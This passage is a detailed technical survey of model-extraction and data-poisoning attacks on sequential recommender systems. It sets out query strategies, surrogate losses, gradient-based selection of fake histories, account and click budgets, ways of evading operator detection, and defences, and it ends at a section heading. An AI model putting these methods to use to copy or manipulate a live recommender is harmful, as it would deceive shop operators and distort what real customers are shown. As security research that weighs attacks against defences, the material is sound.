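If the model's estimates were perfect, anyone could sample a realistic first item, sample each later item from the model's predictions, and get histories with the same statistics as the real ones. Language models write sentences the same way. A shop that trains an accurate recommender has therefore also built a generator of imitation customer histories, even if it never publishes the real ones.

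The attacker's version is cruder because the lists contain no probabilities. Suppose 60% of visitors go from item A to B and 40% go to C. An attacker who draws evenly from the list after A picks B, C and the item in 100th place equally often. The first item in each sequence is also as likely to be an obscure product as a bestseller. These errors can accumulate because each draw becomes part of the next query.

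### Learning from ranks

The surrogate has to learn from the order of each list. Let $s_i$ be the surrogate's score for the item that the victim put in place $i$ of a list of $k$ items, and let $r_i$ be its score for an item drawn at random from the catalogue. Yue and colleagues minimise

$$L = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}\max(0,\, s_{i+1}-s_i+\lambda_1) \;+\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\max(0,\, r_i-s_i+\lambda_2).$$

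The left-hand sum trains the surrogate to reproduce the victim's order by adding a penalty whenever an item doesn't outscore the next one by at least the margin $\lambda_1$. The right-hand sum trains it to pick out the items that belong on the list by adding a penalty whenever a listed item doesn't outscore the random item paired with it by at least $\lambda_2$.

Suppose the surrogate gives the victim's top three items scores of 2.0, 2.3 and 1.0, and $\lambda_1$ is 0.5. The second item outscores the first, so that pair has a loss of 2.3 − 2.0 + 0.5 = 0.8. The third is far enough below the second to add no loss, so the average over the two pairs is 0.4. If the random items score 0.2, 1.9 and −1.0 and $\lambda_2$ is 1.0, only the second random item is too close to the top item it is paired with. Its loss is 1.9 − 2.3 + 1.0 = 0.6, or 0.2 when averaged over the three pairs. The total loss is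 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Training will raise the first item's score and lower the score of the random item at 1.9. The left-hand sum pushes the second item's score down with a weight of 1/2, and the right-hand sum pushes it up with a weight of 1/3, so the score falls.

This loss treats a swap between first and second place like a swap between 99th and 100th, although customers mostly see the top of the list. *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems* adds a term that gives more weight to higher places. With its published settings, first place in a list of 100 counts about 6.7 times as much as last place. In its tests on three models and three datasets, the copy reproduced an average of 62.7% of the victim's top ten, up from 57.4%.

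### How close the copies came

That share is called Agreement@10. It is 0.7 if seven of the victim's top ten items are also in the surrogate's top ten, in any order. Yue and colleagues generated 5,000 sequences for each victim and trained a surrogate of the same type. For comparison, they also queried the victims with sequences of items drawn at random from the catalogue. Each cell below gives the agreement for random queries, then for autoregressive ones.

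| Victim | MovieLens-1M | Steam | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| NARM | 0.605, 0.747 | 0.642, 0.722 | 0.511, 0.425 |
| SASRec | 0.516, 0.662 | 0.556, 0.702 | 0.213, 0.357 |
| BERT4Rec | 0.488, 0.593 | 0.490, 0.667 | 0.043, 0.291 |

Autoregressive queries averaged 0.574 and random ones 0.452. Random queries work because, even when the history is nonsensical, the victim's output still reflects what it recommends after the last item.

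Yue and colleagues also report that the copies kept about 95% of the victims' hit rate on real users' next items. This is less impressive, since they ranked each of those items against only 100 random ones. A copy can do fairly well on that test while recommending quite different things. The BERT4Rec copy made with random queries on Beauty had a hit rate of 0.352, against the victim's 0.515, but shared only 4% of its top ten. (Guessing among 101 items would give an agreement of about 10%, so they presumably measured agreement on the full catalogue.)

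The low scores on Beauty led them to test whether sparse data makes a victim harder to copy. They removed all customers and products with fewer than five interactions, then raised the threshold step by step to eight. Between thresholds of five and eight, agreement rose from 0.651 to 0.791 for SASRec and from 0.561 to 0.717 for BERT4Rec. NARM's agreement peaked at 0.726 with a threshold of seven. However, the filter also removes products, so the same 5,000 sequences cover more of the remaining catalogue, and the experiment can't separate this effect from that of denser data.

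An attacker may not know what type of model the victim is. Yue and colleagues tested each type of surrogate against all three types of victim. NARM surrogates had the highest average agreement, 0.597, followed by SASRec at 0.548 and BERT4Rec at 0.471. The NARM figure is slightly above the 0.574 for surrogates of the same type as the victim, so an attacker with 5,000 sequences could use NARM every time. More sequences helped a lot at first but little after that.

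### The real number of queries

Yue and colleagues count each sequence as one query, although the victim model returns a recommendation list after every item. 5,000 sequences therefore require a million lists on MovieLens-1M, where each sequence has 200 items, and 250,000 on Steam and Beauty, where each has 50.

MovieLens-1M contains about a million ratings, so the attacker requests roughly one list per rating in the victim's data. The attacker requests about 0.7 lists per interaction for Beauty and about 0.06 for Steam, which has 4.2 million interactions. At one click every ten seconds, day and night, a single browser would take 116 days to collect a million lists and 29 days to collect 250,000.

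If the site keeps one history per account, each sequence also needs a new account. The attacker would then need 5,000 accounts to copy the MovieLens recommender, but only 60 to poison it with the usual 1% of fake users. A site that treats every visit as a new session is much easier to query, because the attacker can start a new sequence by deleting a cookie.

On a live site, the operator would also log the attacker's clicks and might retrain the recommender on them before the attacker has finished copying it. The model would then change during the copying, partly because of the attacker's own clicks.

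### Reaching the rest of the catalogue

Random queries beat autoregressive ones for NARM on Beauty, and a later test suggests this was not due to chance. *LLM4MEA* (Zhao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of query on Beauty, Steam and Amazon's game reviews, again with 5,000 sequences. The table shows the Agreement@10 for each kind, averaged over NARM, SASRec and BERT4Rec, with the paper's own method in the last row.

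| Queries | Beauty (54,542 items) | Games (23,464 items) | Steam (13,046 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.656 | 0.560 | 0.665 |
| Autoregressive (Yue and colleagues) | 0.387 | 0.561 | 0.747 |
| LLM4MEA | 0.678 | 0.633 | 0.781 |

Random queries do better compared with autoregressive ones as the catalogue grows, probably because the victim's lists keep returning to the same items. On Beauty, Zhao and colleagues found that after about 50 rounds of autoregressive generation, the lists contained almost no new items. A surrogate learns little about items that appear in neither the queries nor the lists. Random queries avoid this problem because 250,000 draws from 54,542 items include each item between four and five times on average and miss only about 1% of the catalogue.

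Coverage of the catalogue explains the results better than weak sequential patterns in Beauty, which Zhao and colleagues suggest also contributed. When Klenitskiy and colleagues shuffled users' histories, accuracy fell far more on their version of Beauty than on Steam. If realistic order made autoregressive queries informative, those queries should have had their biggest advantage on Beauty.

The size of random queries' lead on Beauty is uncertain. Yue and colleagues measured an agreement of 0.043 for BERT4Rec with random queries, while Zhao and colleagues measured 0.701 with the same dataset and number of sequences. Nobody has explained the difference.

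Zhao and colleagues also compared the queries' statistics with those of the real histories. On average, their own queries were 65% closer to the real histories than autoregressive queries in item frequency, but only 11% closer than random ones. For pairs of neighbouring items, they were 5% closer than autoregressive queries and 16% closer than random ones. This implies that autoregressive queries match the real histories better than random queries in which item follows which, but worse in item frequency.

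LLM4MEA replaces the random draw from the victim's list with a choice by a language model, GPT-4o-mini. The model reads part of the history, sums up what this imaginary customer seems to like, and picks a suitable next item. Language models tend to pick from the top of a list regardless of what the items are, so the program shuffles the list first. It also adds random sequences until they are expected to cover 90% of the catalogue. On Beauty this takes about 126,000 random clicks, or half of the 5,000 sequences if each has 50 items. Without the random sequences, agreement for NARM on Beauty falls from 0.639 to 0.400. The language model costs about $38 for the NARM attack on Beauty, or $7.69 if it picks five items at a time.

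### What a few real histories add

An attacker who has some real histories can use them to make better queries. *Model Stealing Attack against Recommender System* (2023) combined part of the victim's data with auxiliary data. In *Few-Shot Model Extraction Attacks Against Sequential Recommender Systems*, Zhang and Liu (2024) gave the attacker at most 10% of the victim's data and used it only to guide the queries, not to train the surrogate directly.

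Zhang and Liu train two small models on the real histories. One, the sampler, learns which item on the victim's list a person would choose. The other determines when the next click should come from outside the list, because real people also look at things that nobody recommended. They also add a repair loss, which corrects items that the surrogate ranks too high or too low compared with the victim's list.

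With 10% of the data and 5,000 sequences, agreement averaged 0.643, compared with 0.570 for autoregressive queries in the same tests. Most of the gain came from Beauty, where the average rose from 0.352 to 0.514. The average for MovieLens-1M and Steam together rose only from 0.679 to 0.707. Adding the repair loss to ordinary autoregressive queries raised the overall average by only about 0.01.

An attacker with 1% of the real data does almost as well as one with 10%. For NARM on Beauty, agreement was 0.410 without real data, 0.618 with 1% and 0.648 with 10%. One per cent is about 400 customers' histories, which an attacker might collect from public reviews.

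Closer imitation of people's choices probably does not explain why the queries improved. Zhang and Liu report a score they label AUC for each of the small models, and guessing gets 0.5 on that measure. For NARM on Beauty, the sampler scored between 0.53 and 0.56, so it barely learned which listed item a person would pick. The model that decides when to leave the list scored between 0.70 and 0.76. Leaving the list brings in items that the victim seldom recommends, so the improvement on Beauty may again come mostly from wider coverage of items. Zhang and Liu did not test this explanation by running a comparison in which queries left the list at random moments.

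### Sim4Rec: looking for disagreement

In *Sim4Rec* (AAAI 2025), Wang, Su and colleagues try to get more out of each query without any real data. They noticed that autoregressive sequences contain too many popular items and repeat themselves, sometimes consisting almost entirely of one item.

Sim4Rec therefore makes repeated choices less likely. When it draws from the victim's list, it gives an item a weight of 1 if it has not yet generated that item, 1/2 if it has generated it once, 1/3 if twice, and still less if more often. It also halves the weight of any item already in the current sequence. It then trains a recurrent network, the generator, to produce sequences like these.

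The generator and the surrogate then train against each other. The generator earns a reward for sequences on which the surrogate's ranking differs most from the victim's, and the surrogate learns from the victim's outputs on those sequences. This avoids using queries on histories where the surrogate already matches the victim. Because items are discrete, Wang and colleagues train the generator by reinforcement learning. They also keep old sequences in a memory and mix them into later training, because the surrogate would otherwise forget what it had learned.

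They tested Sim4Rec with only 1,000 sequences, on NARM and SASRec victims, with surrogates of both types. Agreement averaged 0.524 over the three usual datasets, compared with 0.400 for the method of Yue and colleagues. Nearly all of the gain came from SASRec victims, for which agreement rose by an average of 0.21, compared with 0.03 for NARM victims.

The results also suggest that NARM is not always the best surrogate. With 1,000 autoregressive sequences on Steam, a NARM copy of SASRec reached an agreement of only 0.187, compared with 0.502 for a SASRec copy. Sim4Rec raised these to 0.579 and 0.645. Knowing the victim's type may matter more when the attacker can make few queries.

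Wang and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed. The average fell to 0.460 without the contest between generator and surrogate, still above the older method, and to 0.377 without the preparatory training on varied sequences, slightly below it. Searching for disagreement helps only if the generator already produces reasonable histories. Otherwise, the generator can presumably get high rewards for strange sequences that give the surrogate no information about real users.

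At one list per item, 1,000 sequences still require 200,000 lists on MovieLens-1M and 50,000 on the other datasets. The total may be higher, because the preparatory sequences also come from querying the victim, and Wang and colleagues do not say whether the 1,000 include them.

### Would the operator notice?

Yue and colleagues argue that autoregressive queries are hard to detect because they resemble real users' behaviour. They support this with a plot in which these queries match the real data distribution better than random ones do, but they did not run a detector on the queries. The repetition that Wang and colleagues found and the length of the sequences would both make detection easier. Every query sequence for Beauty has 50 items, while the average customer has nine interactions.

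The attacker could use shorter sequences, but would need more of them. Collecting 250,000 lists with nine-item histories takes nearly 28,000 sequences, about 70% of the number of real customers in the Beauty data.

Zhang and Chen (2023), in *Defense Against Model Extraction Attacks on Recommender Systems*, doubt that detection can work. They argue that real browsing is so irregular that it is hard to define an abnormal sequence, and that an attacker can evade a detector by changing the query pattern. This is a good argument about single sequences, but an operator can also count new accounts and requests, and an attacker can't hide a sudden increase in either by choosing different items. Small shops that monitor these counts would notice an increase most easily. On a platform with hundreds of millions of clicks a day, 250,000 requests spread over several weeks would be hard to notice, though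 copying a recommender with a larger catalogue would probably also take more queries.

Operators can instead make the answers less useful for copying. The simplest way is to return shorter lists. Zhao and colleagues got better copies as the lists grew from 10 to 200 items, and few customers look at 100 suggestions. Zhang and Liu's attack still worked with lists of 50. Zhao and colleagues also replaced a tenth of each list with random items, which they say made the recommendations slightly worse. On Beauty, this lowered LLM4MEA's agreement with NARM from 0.639 to 0.448. It had no effect on the autoregressive attack, which had reached only 0.321.

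Zhang and Chen train the victim together with a simulated thief. At each step, they calculate which changes to the victim's list would most increase the thief's loss, and train the victim towards those changes while keeping it accurate. They compared this with shuffling the list. On Steam, the copy still matched or even outperformed the victim when the list was shuffled. Shuffling hides the order of the items but not which items are on the list, and the right-hand sum in the loss depends only on which items are there. Zhang and Chen's defence made the Steam copies much worse, though it seemed to reduce the victim's accuracy slightly more than shuffling did.

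Such defences can become less effective as the number of queries grows. Reversing the list protected the MovieLens-1M model about as well as Zhang and Chen's method against 1,000 sequences, but failed against 5,000. *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a simpler kind of model. At 3,000 queries, its altered answers made copies less accurate, but the copies still improved with more queries.

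A watermark lets the owner recognise a stolen copy. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Green-Red Watermarking for Recommender Systems*, use a secret key to choose items and slightly raise their scores, then test whether a suspect model recommends those items too often. The mark survived extraction by the method of Yue and colleagues, and it lowered the agreement of a SASRec copy from 0.424 to 0.326. The test is useful against a competitor who puts the copy online, but someone who uses the copy only to design fake sequences can keep it on a private computer, where the owner cannot test it.

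## Turning the copied model into fake sequences

An attacker who runs a surrogate on their own computer can see a score for every item and how each score responds to a change in the history, which the victim model doesn't expose. Yue and colleagues used this information to write fake histories for poisoning and to pollute real ones. Their fake histories had a large effect on only one of three datasets, and a perfect copy of the victim model would hardly have improved them.

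### Fillers that do not fit

A fake history in their attack starts with the target and then alternates between fillers and targets. To choose a filler, the program first puts a random item in the empty place and feeds the history to the surrogate. It then takes the loss $L = -\log p(T)$, where $p(T)$ is the surrogate's probability that the target comes next, and computes the gradient of $L$ with respect to the random item's vector $e$. The gradient points towards vectors that make the target less likely, so the program steps the other way:

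$$\tilde e = e - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_e L).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, which researchers first used to fool image classifiers. An image with slightly changed pixels is still an image, but no item in the catalogue has exactly the vector $\tilde e$, so the program compares $\tilde e$ with the vectors of real items. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. It takes the ten items least similar to $\tilde e$, draws one of them at random as the filler, adds the target, and moves to the next place in the sequence.

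As a two-dimensional example, let $e$ be (0.2, −0.1) and the gradient (0.03, −0.5). With $\epsilon = 1$, as in the experiments, $\tilde e$ is (−0.8, 0.9). An item at (−0.5, 0.6) has a similarity of almost 1 to $\tilde e$, so the surrogate probably predicts the target after it. An item at (0.7, −0.4) has a similarity of −0.95 and would make a good filler. The method is rough because it uses only the signs of the gradient, so the entries 0.03 and −0.5 shift $e$ by the same amount.

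For profile pollution, Yue and colleagues reverse the choice. The program takes the ten items most similar to $\tilde e$, tries each one in the surrogate, and keeps the one that raises the target's score most. Pollution leaves the model unchanged, so the attacker needs a history from which the existing model already predicts the target. Poisoning works by changing the model in training, and a pair that the model already predicts well changes it little. An implausible filler therefore moves the target's vector the most. Yue and colleagues hope that the retrained model will then predict the target even after items that seem unrelated to it.

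LOKI does nearly the opposite by reserving a group of items that the target users have already chosen. The associations it teaches the recommender may be weaker, but they involve items in those users' histories. Yue and colleagues' program does not account for how many real customers ever interact with a filler item, and their attacker has no popularity data to check this.

### What the fake histories achieved

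Yue and colleagues promoted 25 targets at once, picking one at random whenever a fake history needed a target. This reduced retraining and avoided large numbers of similar fake histories. They added 1% fake users, retrained NARM, SASRec and BERT4Rec once, and ranked each target against 100 random items for every user. On the Beauty dataset, the targets' average NDCG@10 rose from 0.066 to 0.240. The attack also did better than alternating the targets with random items or with items similar to them.

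Across all models and datasets, they report relative gains of 30.8% for popular targets (the top fifth of the catalogue), over 300% for middle ones and over 1,000% for unpopular ones (the bottom fifth). The absolute values are more modest, and the table gives the NDCG@10 before and after poisoning, averaged over the three models.

| Targets | MovieLens-1M | Steam | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 0.207, 0.256 | 0.317, 0.341 | 0.256, 0.422 |
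| Middle | 0.036, 0.056 | 0.011, 0.020 | 0.027, 0.220 |
| Unpopular | 0.007, 0.022 | 0.000, 0.004 | 0.004, 0.119 |

Unpopular targets have the largest relative gains because they start from almost nothing. In absolute terms, popular targets gained the most, at 0.080 on average, followed by middle ones at 0.074 and unpopular ones at 0.044. The Beauty dataset accounts for 86% of the gain for unpopular targets. Without it, the relative gains would be about 14% for popular targets, 64% for middle ones and 250% for unpopular ones.

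If a target were equally likely to land in any of the 101 places, its expected NDCG@10 would be 0.045, which is the sum of $1/\log_2(r+1)$ over the first ten places, divided by 101. SASRec's unpopular targets on MovieLens-1M rose fourfold, from 0.008 to 0.032, but still scored below this random baseline. On Steam, even the middle targets stayed below it.

Beauty's sparse data can partly explain why the attack did so much better there. If the fake histories were as long as the sequences used for extraction, and half the items in each were targets, every Beauty target received about 400 fake clicks, while the average product has fewer than seven real ones. On the same assumptions, a MovieLens target received about 240, fewer than the average film's roughly 290 real ratings.

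The Steam results don't fit this explanation. By the same calculation, each target received about 3,300 fake clicks. Games in the top fifth of the catalogue average at most about 1,600 real clicks, because the whole dataset has only 4.2 million. A recommender that counted clicks would have ranked the targets among the popular games. But the middle targets scored only 0.020 after the attack, while popular games scored 0.317 before it.

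The models may have learned the planted pattern without applying it to real users. Every prefix in a fake history contains at least one of the 25 targets, and about half the items in the longer prefixes are targets. A model can predict these histories well by learning that someone who keeps clicking on targets will click on another. Few real users have such a history, so learning this would rarely change their recommendations. If so, the model's sensitivity to context protects it here, and repeating the targets more often adds little. Yue and colleagues did not test their own method with fewer targets, although they suggest doing so to make the alternation less conspicuous. The histories from their Q-learning agent contained targets less often and worked less well, but the agent also chose the other items differently, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of using fewer targets.

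How much the order of items contributes is also uncertain. If the fake histories were shuffled, a target would still be the answer in about half of the training pairs, but only about half of those targets would directly follow a filler. The rest would follow another target. Yue and colleagues did not publish a comparison with shuffled histories, which would show how much alternating targets and fillers matters. Their attacks with random or similar fillers keep the alternation, and the Q-learning agent changes the choice of items as well as their order, so neither isolates the effect of order.

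### Why a better copy would hardly help

Yue and colleagues repeated both attacks using the victim model instead of the copy. The effect of profile pollution depended on the quality of the copy. With NARM, attacks designed on the copy were 94.8% as effective as those designed on the victim on MovieLens-1M, but only 66.2% on Steam and 55.6% on Beauty, where the copies were poorer. For poisoning, the copy and the victim gave comparable results.

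A pollution attack needs a detailed copy of the model, because it depends on how one fixed model responds to a few added items. A much rougher copy is enough for the poisoning program, which picks at random among ten items from the bottom of a similarity ranking and only needs that ranking to be roughly right.

Even with perfect access to the victim, this program's gradient would show only how the current model's prediction changes with the history. The attacker most needs to know how training on that history will change the model's parameters, and what real users will then see. This is the outer problem of the two-level formulation, which the program does not address. Yue and colleagues similarly suggest that the bottleneck may be the algorithm that generates the fake histories rather than the similarity of the copy. An attacker with a passable copy would probably gain more by improving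 the fake histories than by querying the victim another hundred thousand times to improve the copy.

Profile pollution was much more effective than poisoning on MovieLens-1M. Adding ten items per user raised the NDCG@10 of unpopular targets from below 0.01 to at least 0.70 in all three models. On Beauty, where Yue and colleagues added only two items per user, unpopular targets scored 0.001 in NARM and 0.010 in BERT4Rec, compared with 0.086 and 0.036 under poisoning. An unpopular product may have no similar items that would lead an existing model to recommend it, but poisoning can create that connection.

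### Little evidence from real sessions

NARM is the only session-based recommender among these victims, but Yue and colleagues trained it on long-term user histories instead of sessions. These histories average 166 items on MovieLens-1M, 13 on Steam and 9 on Beauty. LOKI's published experiments did not use sessions either. Zhang and colleagues explain how to form training pairs for session-based models, but they attacked BPRMF and FPMC using the purchase histories of identifiable Amazon customers.

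The gap is wide because many session-based recommenders work differently from NARM. *Session-based Recommendation with Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) introduced SR-GNN for anonymous sessions. It turns each session into a graph whose nodes are items, with an arrow from each item to the one clicked directly after it (*Session-based Recommender Systems*, 2025). A neural network passes information along the arrows to compute a vector for each item, and combines these into a vector for the session. *Graph and Sequential Neural Networks in Session-based Recommendation* (2024) calls SR-GNN a pioneering work and notes that many graph-based models followed it. There appears to be no published poisoning test on SR-GNN or on logs of anonymous sessions.

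The alternating attack's effect on such a model is hard to predict. In SR-GNN's graph, a fake session with a single target becomes a star, with the target at the center and arrows to and from each filler. Swapping two fillers in the middle of the session produces the same star, so the graph loses most of the order among the fillers. It keeps the step from each filler to the target, which is what the attacker cares about. But the attack's long histories would look odd in a log of short visits.

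With anonymous logs, the attacker would also not need to register accounts. The Beauty attack used 402 accounts with up to 50 clicks each, or about 20,000 clicks. The attacker could spread these over roughly 4,000 visits of five clicks each. This would supply about 16,000 training pairs instead of nearly 20,000, because the first click of each visit has no earlier click to pair with. The operator could still limit visits from one address or device.

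### Fake users or altered histories

Researchers disagree about which attack is practical on sites that do require accounts. In *Potent but Stealthy* (AAAI 2026), Su, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue that poisoning can be impractical because it needs large-scale access to accounts or large numbers of fake profiles. They instead alter a few items in the histories of real users. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2024) take the same approach in *Precision Profile Pollution Attack on Sequential Recommenders via Influence Function*. They call it more subtle than poisoning, but do not argue that fake accounts are too hard to get.

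Both groups call their attacks profile pollution, but in the terms used so far, they are data poisoning through existing users' accounts. The attacks change histories in the training data, which affects everyone's recommendations once the operator retrains the model. The dispute is about whether it is easier to create users or to tamper with existing ones.

Zhang and colleagues say that attackers can easily buy accounts for fake users on the underground market, and cite a BuzzFeed News story about the tricks of Amazon sellers. An attacker may also need fewer accounts than researchers usually assume. *Single-User Injection for Invisible Shilling Attack against Recommender Systems* (2023) reports promising results with a single fake user connected to at most 50 items. But none of the seven recommenders in its experiments uses the order of interactions, so the results are weak evidence about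 sequential recommenders.

One advantage of tampering is that most of the altered account's history is genuine. It also creates no wave of new registrations for the operator to notice, and malware could reach many devices in one campaign. But the attacker has to break into an account or device, whereas anyone can open a new account.

### INFAttack

Du and colleagues' INFAttack adds two items to the end of every user's history on MovieLens-1M, and one each on Steam and Beauty. The attacker is assumed to know the model and all the training data, so INFAttack relies on the same assumption that Yue and colleagues criticised in LOKI.

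For each user, the program tries every item in the catalogue and estimates its effect with an influence function. Let $x$ be the original history, $x'$ the altered one, and $L_T$ a loss that falls as the model becomes more likely to recommend the target to users in general. The estimated influence is

$$I(x, x') = -\nabla_\theta L_T^{\top}\,(H + \lambda \mathbb{1})^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\big(L(x';\theta) - L(x;\theta)\big),$$

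where $\mathbb{1}$ is the identity matrix. LOKI's formula measured the effect of adding an example. This one measures the effect of replacing one history with another, which is why it contains a difference of two losses. The small number $\lambda$ makes the matrix invertible in deep networks, where $H$ alone may not be. Values of 0.005 or 0.01 usually worked best.

Du and colleagues applied the formula to NARM, SASRec, BERT4Rec and Locker, a relative of BERT4Rec with an added mechanism for local patterns. This weakens Yue and colleagues' claim that such calculations are infeasible for deep recommenders, but they still require a lot of computation. Steam, with 334,289 users and 12,012 items, has four billion candidate histories for a single added item, and Du and colleagues give no running times. Their selection rule is also puzzling, because it picks the item whose influence has the largest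 absolute value. Since $L_T$ is a loss, a helpful item has a negative influence, and the largest absolute value could equally belong to the most harmful item. The program presumably handles the sign somewhere, because the attack works.

For 15 random targets on Beauty, INFAttack raised SASRec's NDCG@10 from 0.069 to 0.320. The choice of which items to add clearly matters. With NARM on Beauty, 12.6% of users had a target in their top ten before the attack, 13.0% after the program added random items, and 37.2% after it added the chosen ones. The chosen item could be the target itself, but Du and colleagues do not report how often it was. They also do not compare INFAttack with simply appending the target to every history.

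INFAttack did little for unpopular targets, except with SASRec on MovieLens-1M, where the score rose from 0.008 to 0.121. In the other 19 combinations of model and dataset, the score after the attack was at most 0.014. On Beauty it was 0.005 for NARM, 0.011 for SASRec and 0.002 for BERT4Rec, far below what Yue and colleagues achieved with fake users, though the comparison is rough. The two papers have 27 pre-attack scores in common, and 26 of them are identical to three decimals even though Du and colleagues describe a version of Beauty with 22,363 users and Yue and colleagues one with 40,226, so the two sets of scores are very unlikely to be independent measurements.

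Changing everyone's history also makes the recommender worse. The hit rate for users' true next items fell by between 6% and 22%, depending on the model and dataset. Du and colleagues acknowledge that a large drop may lead the operator to detect the attack, though the other attacks they tried usually did more damage.

### CREAT

CREAT, an attack by Su and colleagues, changes only 10% of the histories. In each of these, it replaces at most one item on Beauty and at most two on MovieLens-1M and MovieLens-20M. The replacement is always the target item, so the attacker chooses only where to put it.

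A reinforcement-learning agent makes this choice. It earns one reward when the target's vector is far from the vectors of the items before and after it, and another when the pieces of history around the inserted targets differ from one another. This resembles Yue and colleagues' use of unrelated fillers, except that CREAT looks for dissimilar neighbours in an existing history. After learning to maximise these rewards, the agent trains again with a limit on how far the altered history may move from the original in the recommender's vector space. The limit applies to the whole history and to short runs of neighbouring items.

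CREAT had its largest advantage with BERT4Rec on Beauty, where it put the target in the top ten for 26.0% of users. The best of the other attacks reached 1.1%, and the figure was zero without an attack. In the other five combinations of model and dataset, CREAT's hit rate ranged from twice that of the best alternative (NARM on Beauty) to only 8% higher (BERT4Rec on MovieLens-20M), so Su and colleagues' statement that CREAT wins by over 20% on every measure is too strong. These figures are for targets of middling popularity. For unpopular targets on Beauty, CREAT reached 20.0% with BERT4Rec but only 1.0% with NARM.

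CREAT always inserts the same item, so it comes closer than most attacks to testing the effect of position. Su and colleagues removed the rewards for unsuitable surroundings, so the agent chose positions only for stealth. On Beauty, the attack kept 90% of its hit rate with NARM and 73% with BERT4Rec, which suggests that the target's presence mattered more there than its exact position. On MovieLens-1M, it kept only 16% with NARM and 28% with BERT4Rec. However, the hit rates in this test do not match the main results. The hit rate for the complete attack on NARM with Beauty is 0.563 in one table and 0.150 in the other, with no explanation.

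Adversarial training also weakened CREAT less than it weakened other attacks. Su and colleagues chose this defence because it was designed for altered histories. With BERT4Rec, CREAT lost 26% of its hit rate, while three other attacks lost between 45% and 56%.

### Counting accounts and clicks

The case against fake users looks weaker after counting the accounts each attack needs. The figures below follow from the published settings, assuming fake histories of the maximum length and each paper's own version of the Beauty dataset.

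| Attack | Accounts, MovieLens-1M | Clicks, MovieLens-1M | Accounts, Beauty | Clicks, Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues (fake users) | 60 | 12,000 | 402 | 20,100 |
| INFAttack (altered histories) | 6,040 | 12,080 | 22,363 | 22,363 |
| CREAT (altered histories) | 604 | 1,208 | 2,236 | 2,236 |

INFAttack adds about as many clicks as the fake users do, and needs access to every customer's account. CREAT changes far fewer clicks, which is an advantage if the operator looks for unusual activity. But it needs ten times as many accounts as the fake-user attack on MovieLens-1M and more than five times as many on Beauty, and all of these accounts belong to other people. If needing access to accounts makes poisoning impractical, as Su and colleagues argue, their own attack has a worse version of the same problem.

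CREAT also has to remove a real item to make room for the target. Malware can add a click from a user's device, but the record of an earlier purchase is on the operator's server. Some sites let users delete entries from their history, though the operator may still keep them for training. Adding the target without deleting anything would be easier, but CREAT's published results are for replacing items.

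Neither group directly compared fake users with altered histories. Using each method to promote the same targets in the same model, and recording the accounts and clicks each needed, could settle part of the dispute. Su and colleagues included an attack that originally used fake users, but they adapted it to alter real histories like the other attacks they tested.

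## Poisoning the pre-training stage, 2023

The attacks described so far target models trained only to predict the next item. Some sequential recommenders also learn from self-supervised tasks, which a program generates from users' histories, such as recognising that two altered copies of a history come from the same user. An operator can use such tasks for pre-training, training a model on general data before tuning it for its final job. Two papers presented at the SIGIR conference in 2023 describe attacks that poison this stage, one by an outsider with fake accounts and the other by the company that supplies the pre-trained model.

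### Learning from altered copies

*Contrastive Learning for Sequential Recommendation* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2020) introduced CL4SRec, which makes two altered copies of every history and picks one of three operations for each copy. Crop keeps only a run of consecutive items, mask blanks out random items, and reorder shuffles a run of items. *Learnable Sequence Augmenter for Triplet Contrastive Learning in Sequential Recommendation* (2025) still uses all three.

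A network like SASRec's turns each copy into a vector. Let $h$ and $h'$ be the vectors of two copies of the same history, and $h_k$ the vectors of the copies made from other users' histories in the same training batch. With $N$ users in the batch, there are $2(N-1)$ of these. The contrastive loss is

$$L_{\text{cl}} = -\log \frac{\exp(h\cdot h')}{\exp(h\cdot h') + \sum_k \exp(h\cdot h_k)} .$$

Suppose the batch has two users, and a copy scores 2 with its partner, and 1 and 0 with the other user's two copies. The fraction is 7.39/11.11, and the loss is 0.41. Training lowers the loss by raising the first score and lowering the other two, so copies of the same history move closer together and copies from different users move farther apart.

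Xie and colleagues train on this loss and the usual next-item loss together. They report average gains in ranking accuracy of about 7% to 11% over competing methods. S3-Rec, an earlier system, uses other self-supervised tasks to learn how items, their attributes and whole sequences are related.

### What happens to the target's position

A fake history of five items could have the target T in the middle, [a, b, T, c, d], or at the end, [a, b, c, d, T]. In this example, crop keeps three items, mask hides two, and reorder shuffles three.

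| Operation | T in the middle | T at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Crop | Always keeps T, in first, second or third place | Keeps T in one copy out of three, always last |
| Mask | Hides T in 40% of copies | Hides T in 40% of copies |
| Reorder | Moves T in 67% of copies | Moves T in 22% of copies |

The best place for the target also depends on how the software implements crop. *Explanation Guided Contrastive Learning for Sequential Recommendation* (2022) describes crop as removing the chosen run of items and keeping the rest. If crop removes two of the five items, it deletes a target in the middle position from half the copies and a target in the last position from a quarter.

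Unlike next-item training, the contrastive loss can also promote a target in first place. Suppose the two copies are [T, c, d] and [a, b, \_, c, \_]. To make their vectors similar, the model has to treat a history that begins with T like one that contains a, b and c. If the network simply averaged the vectors of the $m$ items in a copy, one training step on the copy with T would change the target's vector by

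$$e_T \leftarrow e_T + \frac{\alpha}{m}\Big[(1-p)\,h' - \sum_k p_k h_k\Big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $p$ the fraction inside the logarithm above, and $p_k$ the corresponding fraction for copy $k$. The first term moves the target towards the items that accompany it in the fake history. Real users who have chosen those items may then get the target recommended.

The second term works against the attacker because it moves the target away from the other users in the batch, nearly all of whom are real people when the budget is 1%. The contrastive loss therefore helps the attacker with some users and hurts with others, and the formula alone doesn't determine which effect is larger. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) also mention in the survey *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* that strengthening the contrastive loss can spread the vectors evenly through the space, which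 makes the recommender easier to poison.

The order of the fake clicks probably matters less here than in next-item training. Reorder teaches the model to give similar vectors to a history and a shuffled version of it, so the attacker mainly has to choose the right items to appear with the target. The attacker is then freer to arrange the clicks in an order that looks natural.

### Fake histories from a generative adversarial network

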